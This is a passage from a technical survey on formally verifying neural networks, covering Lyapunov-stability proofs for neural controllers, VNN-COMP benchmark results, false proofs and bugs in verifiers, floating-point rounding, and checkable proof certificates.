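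Sensors can make this worse. In one experiment by Yang and colleagues, the quadrotor's state has to be estimated from distances that a laser scanner measures along six rays. Each reading involves the height divided by the cosine of an angle. The tilt can reach 0.2π, the estimate of the tilt can be off by 0.1π, and the rays point up to 0.15π to either side, so the cosine can fall to about 0.16. There the quotient changes quickly and the verifier's planes are steep.

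In continuous time, the condition involves the derivative of V. The system follows a differential equation ẋ = f(x), and V has to fall at every instant, which means ∇V(x)·f(x) < 0. If V is a network with one tanh layer, V(x) = Σ aᵢ·tanh(wᵢ·x + bᵢ) plus a constant, then

∇V(x)·f(x) = Σ aᵢ·(1 − tanh²(wᵢ·x + bᵢ))·(wᵢ·f(x)).

Every neuron now contributes a tanh, a square and a product with the dynamics. According to the α,β-CROWN tutorial, the library auto_LiRPA automatically adds to the network the nodes that compute the gradient, then bounds them like any other operation. The derivative of tanh is also harder to bound tightly than tanh. Wei and colleagues list the largest absolute values of the second and third derivatives of tanh as 0.77 and 2. By the estimate M·w²/8, the gap for the derivative of tanh can be about 2.6 times the gap for tanh on an interval of the same width.

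A ReLU network has no such curvature, but its slope jumps at the boundary between two linear pieces. If a box contains one of these boundaries, the verifier has to allow for both slopes, no matter how small the box is.

### Why tools split the state, and what each dimension costs

A Lyapunov property covers the machine's whole operating range, but the state has few dimensions (two to eight in the studies discussed here), so input splitting is practical. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) says that papers about α,β-CROWN seldom discuss input splitting, although researchers have used it to verify many low-dimensional systems.

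The number of boxes can grow as a power of the dimension. Wei and colleagues prove an upper limit for a simple method that evaluates the function at the centre of each box and subtracts the largest change its slope allows. On the cube from −1 to 1 in n dimensions, with a slope of at most K and a tolerance δ, the number of boxes is at most proportional to

(2√n·K/δ)ⁿ.

For K = 1 and δ = 0.1, the formula gives the following values.

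| Dimensions | Boxes in the worst case |
|---|---|
| 2 | 800 |
| 4 | 2.6 million |
| 6 | 14 billion |
| 8 | 100 trillion |

Actual runs need far fewer boxes, because the tool stops splitting a box once it has verified it, and most of the state space is far from violating the condition. Even so, the box counts in the table show why nobody verifies a 20-dimensional robot this way.

Better bounds let the tool stop splitting at larger boxes. Wei and colleagues use the slope at the centre of the box and a limit on the second derivative. Suppose a function of one variable has a slope and second derivative of at most 1 everywhere, and a slope of 0.1 at the centre of an interval that extends 0.1 to each side. A lower bound based only on the maximum slope subtracts 0.1 from the value at the centre. The refined method subtracts 0.01 for the local slope and 0.005 for the curvature, so its bound is almost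 seven times closer. Wei and colleagues also use third derivatives. To limit these derivatives, they train networks whose slope cannot exceed a fixed value. This makes the networks less flexible, but the limit on the slope of V is less restrictive than it seems, because a Lyapunov function remains valid when multiplied by a positive constant.

### From dReal to α,β-CROWN

*Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2019) is an early version of the approach. The method trains small tanh networks and gives dReal a formula that is true only where the Lyapunov conditions fail. Each counterexample goes into the training set and the network trains again, until dReal finds none. This loop is called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. The check leaves out a region around the target, where V and its rate of change are so close to 0 that dReal's numerical tolerance would produce false counterexamples.

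The method worked in two dimensions. According to Yang and colleagues, it had difficulty in higher dimensions, and others have reported errors and problems reproducing the results. They add that solvers like dReal reach their limits on formulas that combine the controller, dynamics, sensor model and V. Wei and colleagues note that several studies with such solvers used networks of only two layers, and that the choice of network in this field depends heavily on what the verifier can handle. They say dReal works only with ranges of values and runs on ordinary processors, while their own method uses derivatives and runs on a GPU. They tested it on six systems, from an inverted pendulum to an industrial robot arm, and report that it shortens verification considerably.

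dReal has remained useful for simpler functions. In *Safe Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems* (2025), it verifies a quadratic Lyapunov function on a server processor, while α,β-CROWN verifies the neural one on an H100, a data-centre GPU.

Wu and colleagues (2023) replaced dReal with a mixed-integer solver. Yang and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on the networks that Wu and colleagues had trained, so both tools checked the same certificates.

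| System | Dimensions | Mixed-integer solver | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 7.8 s | 11.3 s |
| Path tracking | 2 | 13.3 s | 11.7 s |
| Cart with a pole | 4 | 448 s | 129 s |
| Aircraft with vertical take-off | 6 | 1,935 s | 217 s |

Start-up accounts for most of α,β-CROWN's time on the pendulum. Its advantage grows with the dimension, but neither time in the last row is for a complete proof. Yang and colleagues found that the code of Wu and colleagues had skipped part of the region. The property was supposed to cover states in which at least one of the six coordinates is 0.1 or more away from the target, but the code covered only states in which all six are. That leaves out nearly half of the volume (1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 47%), including every state with an almost level aircraft. Yang and colleagues used the same reduced region to keep the times comparable. With the error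 corrected, the training code of Wu and colleagues no longer finished successfully on this system.

Yang and colleagues then trained their own controllers, using a PGD attack instead of a solver to search for counterexamples and running the verifier only after training. In state feedback, the controller knows the exact state, while in output feedback it has only sensor readings, and a second network, the observer, estimates the state from them. The verifier then needs the estimation errors as extra inputs, which doubles the number of input dimensions.

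| System | Dimensions | Verification time |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, state feedback | 2 | 33 s |
| Path tracking, state feedback | 2 | 39 s |
| Pendulum, output feedback | 4 | 94 s |
| Quadrotor, state feedback | 6 | 1.1 hours |
| Quadrotor, output feedback | 8 | 8.9 hours |

The networks are very small. In the quadrotor experiments, the controller and the observer each have two layers of eight neurons. The 8.9 hours are due to the eight dimensions and the curved functions between the networks, and larger networks would add to that time. Yang and colleagues call the dimensions moderate and name system size as the main limitation.

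The tasks were also harder than those in earlier work. Earlier pendulum studies allowed a motor torque of 8.15 times the maximum torque gravity exerts on the rod, enough to push the rod upright from any position. Yang and colleagues also verified a pendulum whose motor has only a third of gravity's maximum torque. That motor cannot hold the rod more than about 19 degrees from vertical, so the controller has to build up momentum by swinging it.

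### Training the controller for the verifier

A network can satisfy the Lyapunov condition everywhere and still be slow to verify, because training on counterexamples raises h above 0 without tightening the verifier's bound on it. CT-BaB, by Shi, Li and colleagues, trains on the bound itself. Shi also led GenBaB.

The method starts by dividing the state space into a coarse grid of boxes, which serve as the training examples. For each box, it computes a guaranteed bound with auto_LiRPA and adjusts the weights to improve that bound. After each pass through the data, it splits every unproven box in two along the dimension that gives the halves the lowest training loss, so the difficult parts of the state space end up with smaller boxes. Training also includes a PGD term to remove actual counterexamples quickly. After training, α,β-CROWN starts from these boxes and splits them further to carry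 out the final proof.

Verifying the quadrotor with state feedback took 49 seconds instead of 1.1 hours, and the proven region had 16 times the volume. With output feedback, the time fell from 8.9 to 0.8 hours and the volume grew by a factor of 164. The 164-fold gain is useful but less dramatic than it sounds, because in eight dimensions it amounts to stretching the region by a factor of 1.9 in every direction. The 16-fold gain, in six dimensions, amounts to a factor of 1.6.

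α,β-CROWN did the final verification in both cases, so most of the improvement comes from the networks and the ready-made boxes. Verification times from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless the tools ran on the same trained networks. For the same reason, retraining the controller, where possible, may help more than using a faster verifier.

### Cutting away what is already proven

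If the linear lower bound on h has a negative minimum over a box, the box as a whole is unproven, but the part where the bound is positive needs no more work. The Clip-and-Verify step in α,β-CROWN uses this information, which ordinary splitting discards. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) calls the technique domain clipping.

Suppose the box runs from −1 to 1 in two dimensions and the bound is h ≥ x₁ + 0.2x₂ + 0.3. A counterexample requires x₁ < −0.3 − 0.2x₂, and therefore x₁ < −0.1, since x₂ is at least −1. The verifier can shrink the range of x₁ from [−1, 1] to [−1, −0.1], which discards 55% of the box without splitting it. The next bound is then tighter because the box is smaller. For the Lyapunov property, the verifier can make such cuts in two ways, because it can discard a state by proving either that V decreases there or that V is at least ρ.

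### When V is a ReLU network and the dynamics are not

Two papers from 2026 argue that general verifiers are a poor choice when the Lyapunov function V is a ReLU network. Such a network divides the state space into flat-sided regions and is linear on each, so its gradient is constant within a region and the only smooth operations left come from the dynamics. The tool Hyperlyve enumerates the regions and checks the Lyapunov condition on each one, so it never has to bound a jump in the gradient.

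*Hyperlyve: Hyperplane Partitioning for Neural Lyapunov Verification* (2026) compares Hyperlyve with α,β-CROWN on several network sizes and dynamical systems, including one with cubic dynamics, and reports that Hyperlyve was faster on every instance. α,β-CROWN accepts only box-shaped input regions, so the comparison excluded a small box around the target, where the gradient jumps, and split each p-dimensional problem into 4p separate ones. A second *Hyperlyve* paper (2026) extends the method to deep ReLU networks and adds Vibecheck to the comparison. On valid Lyapunov functions, Hyperlyve finished within seconds on problems where α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck reached the one-hour time limit.

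Developers who run their competitors' tools may not find the best settings, and Hyperlyve's advantage applies only to this type of V. The number of regions also rises quickly with the number of neurons and dimensions. Still, settings alone can't explain the gap between a one-hour timeout and a few seconds. The results suggest that input splitting handles the jumps in a ReLU gradient badly. The discrete-time condition avoids that problem because it contains no derivative, which may be one reason the α,β-CROWN team uses discrete time in its own work on controllers.

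### The competition benchmark without the sines

VNN-COMP's Lyapunov benchmark contained nonlinear dynamics in 2024. For 2025, the α,β-CROWN team proposed a version called LSNC-ReLU, in which a shallow ReLU network approximates the dynamics of the two-dimensional quadrotor. The controller and Lyapunov function V come from CT-BaB. The complete network combines the controller, V and the dynamics, and has six inputs and only 275 parameters. Each property covers a randomly chosen shell c₁ < V(x) < c₂. Kaulen and colleagues print the team's description of the benchmark.

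Of the 80 instances, α,β-CROWN verified 68 and falsified 12. No other tool scored a point, but this is weak evidence about their abilities, since most teams did not attempt the benchmark. PyRAT's absence from the results is more notable, because its team had entered every benchmark and it solved many instances on vision transformers hundreds of times larger than these networks. A ReLU version of a Lyapunov problem is evidently not easy just because it is piecewise linear. The input region is wide, and the set where the decrease has to hold depends on V itself.

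A second benchmark, cersyve, also covers controllers and uses only ReLUs, but it tests safety instead of stability. A safety certificate is a function that marks a set of states. The verifier has to show, for the entire state space, that no state in the set violates the safety constraints and that the system never leaves the set once it is inside. Unlike a Lyapunov function, the certificate need not decrease at every step. According to its description, the benchmark has nine control tasks with two to six dimensions, each with one network from before fine-tuning and one from after. The 2025 results cover 12 instances.

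| Tool | Verified | Falsified | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| NNV | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| CORA | 6 | 5 | 1 |

The false properties were easy to disprove, even for SobolBox, which only samples. Only α,β-CROWN and CORA proved all six true properties, but CORA's penalty for one wrong answer exceeded the points it earned for 11 correct ones. With 12 instances, a difference of one or two between tools means little.

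### What a proof about the ReLU model leaves open

As with DC power flow, a piecewise-linear model of the physics lets verifiers built for ReLU networks handle the problem. But a verified instance then shows that V decreases for the network that approximates the quadrotor. The result holds for the quadrotor's equations only if the approximation is accurate enough.

How accurate it has to be follows from a short calculation. Suppose the ReLU model's prediction of the next state is never off by more than η, and V never changes by more than K per unit of distance. Then the true V(x⁺) exceeds the predicted one by at most Kη. If the proof gives a predicted decrease of κV(x), the true V still decreases wherever

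κ·V(x) > K·η.

With κ = 0.01, K = 1 and η = 0.001, this holds only where V(x) > 0.1. Closer to the target, an error of 0.001 is enough to invalidate the guarantee. A small κ makes the property easier to verify but makes the proof more sensitive to errors in the model.

The calculation needs a bound η on the ReLU model's error that is guaranteed over the whole operating range, and the average training error does not provide one. Finding η requires comparing the ReLU model with the true equations, which include sines, so the verifier must handle smooth operations again. This second problem is much smaller, though, because a planar quadrotor's acceleration depends on only three quantities, its tilt and the thrusts of its two rotors, and input splitting works well in three dimensions. The published description of LSNC-ReLU does not mention such a bound.

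Wei and colleagues build the error into the proof from the start. They treat the difference between the model and the true system as an unknown disturbance of limited size and require V to decrease for every disturbance within the limit. The guarantee is as certain as the limit, so if the limit holds only with high probability, the guarantee does too. The method also covers errors that no equation captures, such as those from a gust of wind or a worn motor, as long as their size can be bounded.

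Apart from the model, the shell also limits what a proof establishes. A proof for c₁ < V(x) < c₂ shows that V falls while the state is in the shell, but it does not cover states with V(x) ≤ c₁. In discrete time the system moves in jumps, so one of those states could in principle jump back out past the shell's outer edge. Ruling this out requires verifying the inner states too, or at least proving that one step from them cannot lead to a large V. The 68 verified instances are a good test of verifiers, but none of them on its own establishes that the quadrotor is stable.

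### Following the system step by step

Some tools analyse controllers without a Lyapunov function. They start from a box of initial states, compute a set that contains every state the system can reach after one step, and repeat this for a fixed number of steps. If none of the sets touches a forbidden region, the system is safe for that number of steps. CORA and NNV can both do this, as well as verify single networks.

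Bounding errors accumulate from step to step. Suppose the rod's lean θ starts between 0.5 and 0.6. One step takes it to between 0.487 and 0.590, a range 0.103 wide. A tool that bounds θ, sin θ and tanh 2θ separately and adds the results gets a range 0.114 wide, and the next step starts from this wider range. Zonotopes reduce this growth because they preserve the relations between the terms.

Smooth activations suit this approach because some of them satisfy simple differential equations. The sigmoid, for example, satisfies σ′ = σ(1 − σ). The 2018 *Verisig* paper uses this to treat a sigmoid network as part of the physical system, so that a tool for differential equations can analyse the network and the system together. ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for tools that analyse continuous systems and systems that switch between modes, has a category for neural network controllers, some of them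 with sigmoid or tanh activations. Its results are not directly comparable with the Lyapunov results, because a reachable-set proof holds for one set of starting states and a limited time, whereas a Lyapunov proof holds for an unlimited time but requires finding a suitable V first.

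## Whether the reported answers are correct

Most results on smooth networks are claimed proofs, and a false proof goes unnoticed until someone finds an input that contradicts it.

### Marabou's 96 proofs

On the sigmoid 9×100 network for classifying digits, Marabou's refinement method reportedly verified 96 of 100 images, but a PGD attack leaves only 92 that could be robust. At least four of the 96 claims are therefore false. GenBaB proved 62 of the images robust. If those proofs are sound, the false claims are all among the other 38 images, so there are at most 38 of them.

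The figure comes from *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (2022), in which Wu and colleagues introduced the method. They started from PRIMA's joint enclosures and used Marabou to refine them. The last column adds the limits that Shi and colleagues later found by attack.

| Sigmoid network | PRIMA alone | With refinement | PGD limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6×100 | 52 | 65 | 93 |
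| 6×200 | 65 | 75 | 99 |
| 9×100 | 57 | 96 | 92 |
| ConvSmall | 56 | 63 | 97 |

Refinement added 39 images on the 9×100 network and between 7 and 13 on the others, which should have looked odd. The original table gives the accuracy on unaltered images, 99%, but no attack result to compare with. Shi and colleagues put a question mark beside the count of 96 because it exceeds their limit, and judge the result probably "not fully valid". The other three counts are below their limits and may well be correct, since GenBaB verified more images on each of those networks, but they came from the same method as the 96.

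The paper proves that its algorithm is sound, assuming the underlying solver answers correctly, but a small bug in the code of either one can produce a wrong result. In the small network with two sigmoids, the lines give a lower bound of 0.0917 on h, whose true minimum is 0.1012. If a bug raised the first sigmoid's lower line by 0.01, the computed bound would be 0.1017, and the verifier would report a proof that h > 0.1015, which is false at x = 3.

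### Counterexamples hidden by training

An attack can expose a false proof only by finding a counterexample, but the interesting instances are those where attacks fail. For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) therefore trained networks to have counterexamples at inputs they had chosen. Three of these researchers also helped develop α,β-CROWN.

The inputs are lists of 10 to 75 random numbers with random labels from two classes. Each of 26 networks has 20 inputs, and ten of them have a planted counterexample, a point close to a corner of the box around the input. A 25-dimensional box has about 34 million corners, and a 75-dimensional box has about 4 × 10²².

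The training aimed to make the network narrowly misclassify each planted point but withstand PGD attacks everywhere else in the box, and these goals conflicted. The loss stopped rewarding a larger lead for the wrong class once that lead reached 0.01, because a larger lead made the point easier to find. Ordinary adversarial training failed to make the rest of the box robust, since learning to resist the newest attack undid what the network had learned from earlier ones. Zhou and colleagues solved this by training on the attacks from the last 300 passes through the data together.

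They then ran a much stronger PGD attack, with 5,000 steps from each of 1,000 starting points, and AutoAttack, a collection of several attacks. The attacks missed 206 of the 260 planted counterexamples. On one of the vision transformers, the planted points were on average only 0.0007 from a correctly classified input, in a box that extends 0.2 in each direction.

Six of the 26 networks contain smooth operations, and they account for 49 of the hidden counterexamples. The table shows how many of these instances each tool falsely reported as proven. The last row covers four ReLU networks with average pooling, which replaces small windows of an image with their averages. The figures for α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT are for neuron splitting. A dash means that the tool did not support the network.

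| Networks | Hidden counterexamples | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | Marabou 2023 | Marabou 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanh (2) | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Sigmoid (2) | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vision transformer (2) | 20 | 0 | 0 | – | 19 | – |
| ReLU with average pooling (4) | 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 2023 version of Marabou gave false proofs on 29 of the 49 smooth instances. Its developers suspected that the cause was how it used the quadratic programming part of Gurobi, a commercial solver, but the exact cause remained unknown. The 2024 version produced no false results, but it no longer accepted the transformers.

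The errors of α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from a bug in auto_LiRPA, the library both tools use to compute bounds. Its code for average pooling was written for windows that move by their own width, and it returned wrong bounds without a warning for any other step size. The bug was unrelated to curved functions, since average pooling is linear and among the easiest operations to bound. The developers of auto_LiRPA fixed it with the help of the test cases, and both verifiers adopted the fix.

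### What a clean result is worth

The zeros in the table are weaker evidence of correctness than they look, because a tool that can't prove anything on a network makes no false claims there. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT proved nothing on the ten ordinary inputs of each tanh network and each transformer, where no counterexample is known. On the sigmoid networks they proved 10%. Their bounds were so loose that a moderate error would not have pushed them above zero and produced a proof.

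Zhou and colleagues measured this by deliberately adding bugs to α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. In the first test, the tools shrank the input box and every interval inside the network by a fixed fraction, which is unsound. On four small ReLU networks, neither tool made a false claim until the fraction reached 26%, and on one network it took about 50%. In the second test, the tools randomly discarded subproblems without solving them, and the first false claim appeared when they discarded 38%. A benchmark of this kind catches gross errors, but it would miss a sigmoid line that is slightly too high and could not catch a rounding error.

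The competition adopted the idea for ReLU only. Kaulen and colleagues describe the 2025 version as a network of linear, convolutional and ReLU layers, and state that every instance has a counterexample. The original set also includes ordinary inputs so that developers can't know the answers, but the 2025 version leaves them out. A tool that always returns "unknown" passes the 2025 version. A second set with known answers, SAT ReLU, turns 100 random logic puzzles into networks. Half of the puzzles have a solution and half don't, so the set tests both kinds of answer, but again only on ReLU.

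The competition's only transformer benchmark is the ViT set, whose filter removed nearly every instance that could expose a false proof. In 2023 Marabou claimed all of the ViT instances, but the claims later turned out to be unsound because it used an external solver. ACT also claimed every instance in 2026, 200 out of 200. Running it on the 20 transformer instances of Zhou and colleagues would directly test whether its proofs are sound.

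Ladner and colleagues count each tool's wrong answers across the whole 2026 regular track, treating a missing counterexample as a wrong answer. Agate had 955, NeuralSAT 94, nnenum 58, SuperSimple 14, ACT 10, SobolBox 2, and CORA and α,β-CROWN one each. Few of these were on smooth networks, but those few include most of ACT's and both of SobolBox's. The count on smooth benchmarks is low partly because few of their properties have a known counterexample.

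### Counterexamples that hold on one machine only

Computers round the results of calculations. In single precision, the usual number format on GPUs, a number has about seven significant digits, so adding 1 to 100,000,000 changes nothing. Calculating 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 from left to right therefore gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 1. CPUs and GPUs often add up a layer's terms in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on each.

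In 2025, differences between machines affected the competition's results. Wu (2025), in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, told participants that while preparing the report, the organisers had found inputs that violated a property on the machine where the tool found them but satisfied it on the machine that checked them. Such borderline cases are to be expected, because an attack usually stops at the first violation, however small.

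Such cases are the reason for the two scorings by Kaulen and colleagues, one without a tolerance and one with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. These are the wrong answers on the regular track:

| Tool | No tolerance | Tolerance 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 |

With the tolerance, more counterexamples counted as valid and contradicted more claimed proofs. Each tool's number of credited proofs fell by exactly as much as its number of wrong answers rose. SobolBox lost 382 of its 1,122 credited proofs, all of which were based on samples. Each tool was credited with the same number of counterexamples under both scorings, so apparently the only change was whether a borderline counterexample could overturn another tool's proof. NNV and nnenum swapped fifth and sixth place in the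 overall ranking.

The second column can include correct proofs, because counterexamples are accepted within a tolerance. In the small network, the minimum of h is 0.1012167, so the property h > 0.1012162 is true by a margin of 0.0000005. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, x = 3 still counts as a counterexample, and a tool that has correctly proven the property loses 150 points. Some of NNV's 19 proofs may be correct in this way, and others may rest on its probabilistic method. The published totals don't separate the two.

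The organisers changed the rule for 2026, and a counterexample must now lie exactly inside the permitted input region. They check it by running the network on a CPU with a fixed version of the software. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets its ten points, but the counterexample doesn't count against a tool that claimed a proof. So two tools can give opposite answers on the same instance and both earn full points. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise, noting that the reference run itself uses rounded arithmetic, while many verifiers analyse the network as if it computed with exact real numbers.

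The two years' totals are therefore not comparable. The same NeuralSAT code was entered in both years, but its wrong answers rose from 5 or 17 in the first to 94 in the second, which had a larger set of benchmarks and the new rule.

### What rounding does to the lines

Rounding can also make a proof false. A lower line has to stay below the curve, so a careful program rounds it down. In the small network, the lower line for the first sigmoid, 0.14539z + 0.40044, has coefficients rounded to the nearest 0.00001. At z = −1.54 the line is at 0.176539 and the sigmoid is at 0.176535, so the line is above the curve. Rounding the intercept down to 0.40043 fixes this.

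A program working with seven digits makes smaller errors of the same kind, and smooth operations give it more occasions than ReLU does. The standard for floating-point numbers specifies exactly how machines must round additions and multiplications, but for exponentials, sines and tanh it only makes recommendations. Libraries differ in the last digits, and a verifier that wants to be safe has to know how large the error of its library can be. Each function then has its own weak spot:

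- **Sigmoid.** The true value at z = 20 is about 0.999999998, which single precision stores as 1. A line through that end point is slightly too high. Running the network would also produce a "counterexample" to the true statement that a sigmoid stays below 1.
- **Exponential.** Above about 88.7, the result is too large for single precision and becomes infinity. A softmax may then divide infinity by infinity, which gives the special value "not a number". Every comparison with that value comes out as false. If the code drops a subproblem unless its bound is ≤ 0, it would drop this one as proven. Real attention scores rarely get so large, but the upper end of a loose interval can.
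- **Sine.** α,β-CROWN handles long intervals by shifting their end points by whole periods. The single-precision value of 2π is off by about 0.00000017, and for an input near 1,000 the shift covers 159 periods, which adds up to an error of about 0.00003 unless the code allows for it.

Errors of this size matter only when the final bound is barely positive. This happens regularly in branch-and-bound, because the tool drops each subproblem as soon as its bound exceeds 0, and a run may drop many thousands. A simple precaution is to require a bound above, say, 0.0001 instead of 0. This would leave few additional instances unsolved and cover most ordinary rounding errors in small networks, but it would not prove how large the error can be.

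PyRAT's team is the only one in the 2026 competition that mentions floating-point soundness. It claims this only for runs on a CPU, so the claim may not cover that year's results from a machine with a GPU. The team probably limits the claim because the usual deep-learning libraries for GPUs round to the nearest number and offer no way to round up or down. The α,β-CROWN team states only that its tool runs in 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic. The interval arithmetic in dReal normally rounds outwards at each step.

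So far, programming errors have caused more noticeable problems than rounding. The errors from the pooling bug and in Marabou's false proofs on transformers are far too large to come from rounding in the seventh digit. Rounding errors would be much harder to notice, though, so the lack of recorded cases is only weak evidence that they are rare.

### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier could settle most of these doubts by writing down its proof, so that a much simpler program can check it. For ReLU networks the method is well understood. After enough splits, each subproblem consists of linear inequalities that can't all hold, and there is always a short certificate of that. For example, y − 2x ≥ 0, x ≥ 1 and y ≤ 1 can't all hold, because adding the first, twice the second and the negative of the third gives 0 ≥ 1. The certificate is the list of multipliers 1, 2 and 1. The checker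 only multiplies and adds, and it can do so with exact fractions, so neither a bug in the verifier nor its rounding can make the checker accept a false proof.

Isac, Barrett and others built this into Marabou in 2022. Zhou and colleagues object that such proofs come from one verifier and can't be used to test the others. Kaulen and colleagues cite two 2025 papers that extend the idea. One, by the NeuralSAT team, is on generating and checking proofs. The other, by Elboher, Isac and others, is on proofs for verifiers that work with a simplified network.

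For a smooth operation, the multipliers are not enough, because the checker also has to confirm that every line stays on the right side of its curve. For a single sigmoid, it only has to test a few points, since the gap between the curve and the lower line given above can be smallest only where the two have the same slope, near z = −1.54, or at an end of the interval. But the value of a sigmoid at a fraction other than 0 is never a fraction, so the checker needs guaranteed upper and lower limits for it. Proof assistants, which are programs that check mathematical proofs, already have libraries for computing such limits. Products are easier, because the usual planes for xy follow from multiplying two inequalities and need no approximation.

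The larger obstacle is the size of the proof. If a verifier retunes its lines in every subproblem, the proof has to contain a new set for each one. For a network with 2,000 sigmoids and a proof with 100,000 subproblems, that is 200 million pairs of lines. A verifier could save space by reusing a parent subproblem's lines wherever the interval has not changed, but its bounds would be slightly looser and it would need more splits.

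Without such proofs, the best way to check a result is with a second tool that shares no code with the first. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and SuperSimple all use auto_LiRPA, and the pooling bug showed that two of them can be wrong in the same way on the same instances, so agreement with PyRAT or Vibecheck is stronger evidence. Results from only one tool deserve the least trust. On transformers, these include all of ACT's extra proofs and some of α,β-CROWN's.
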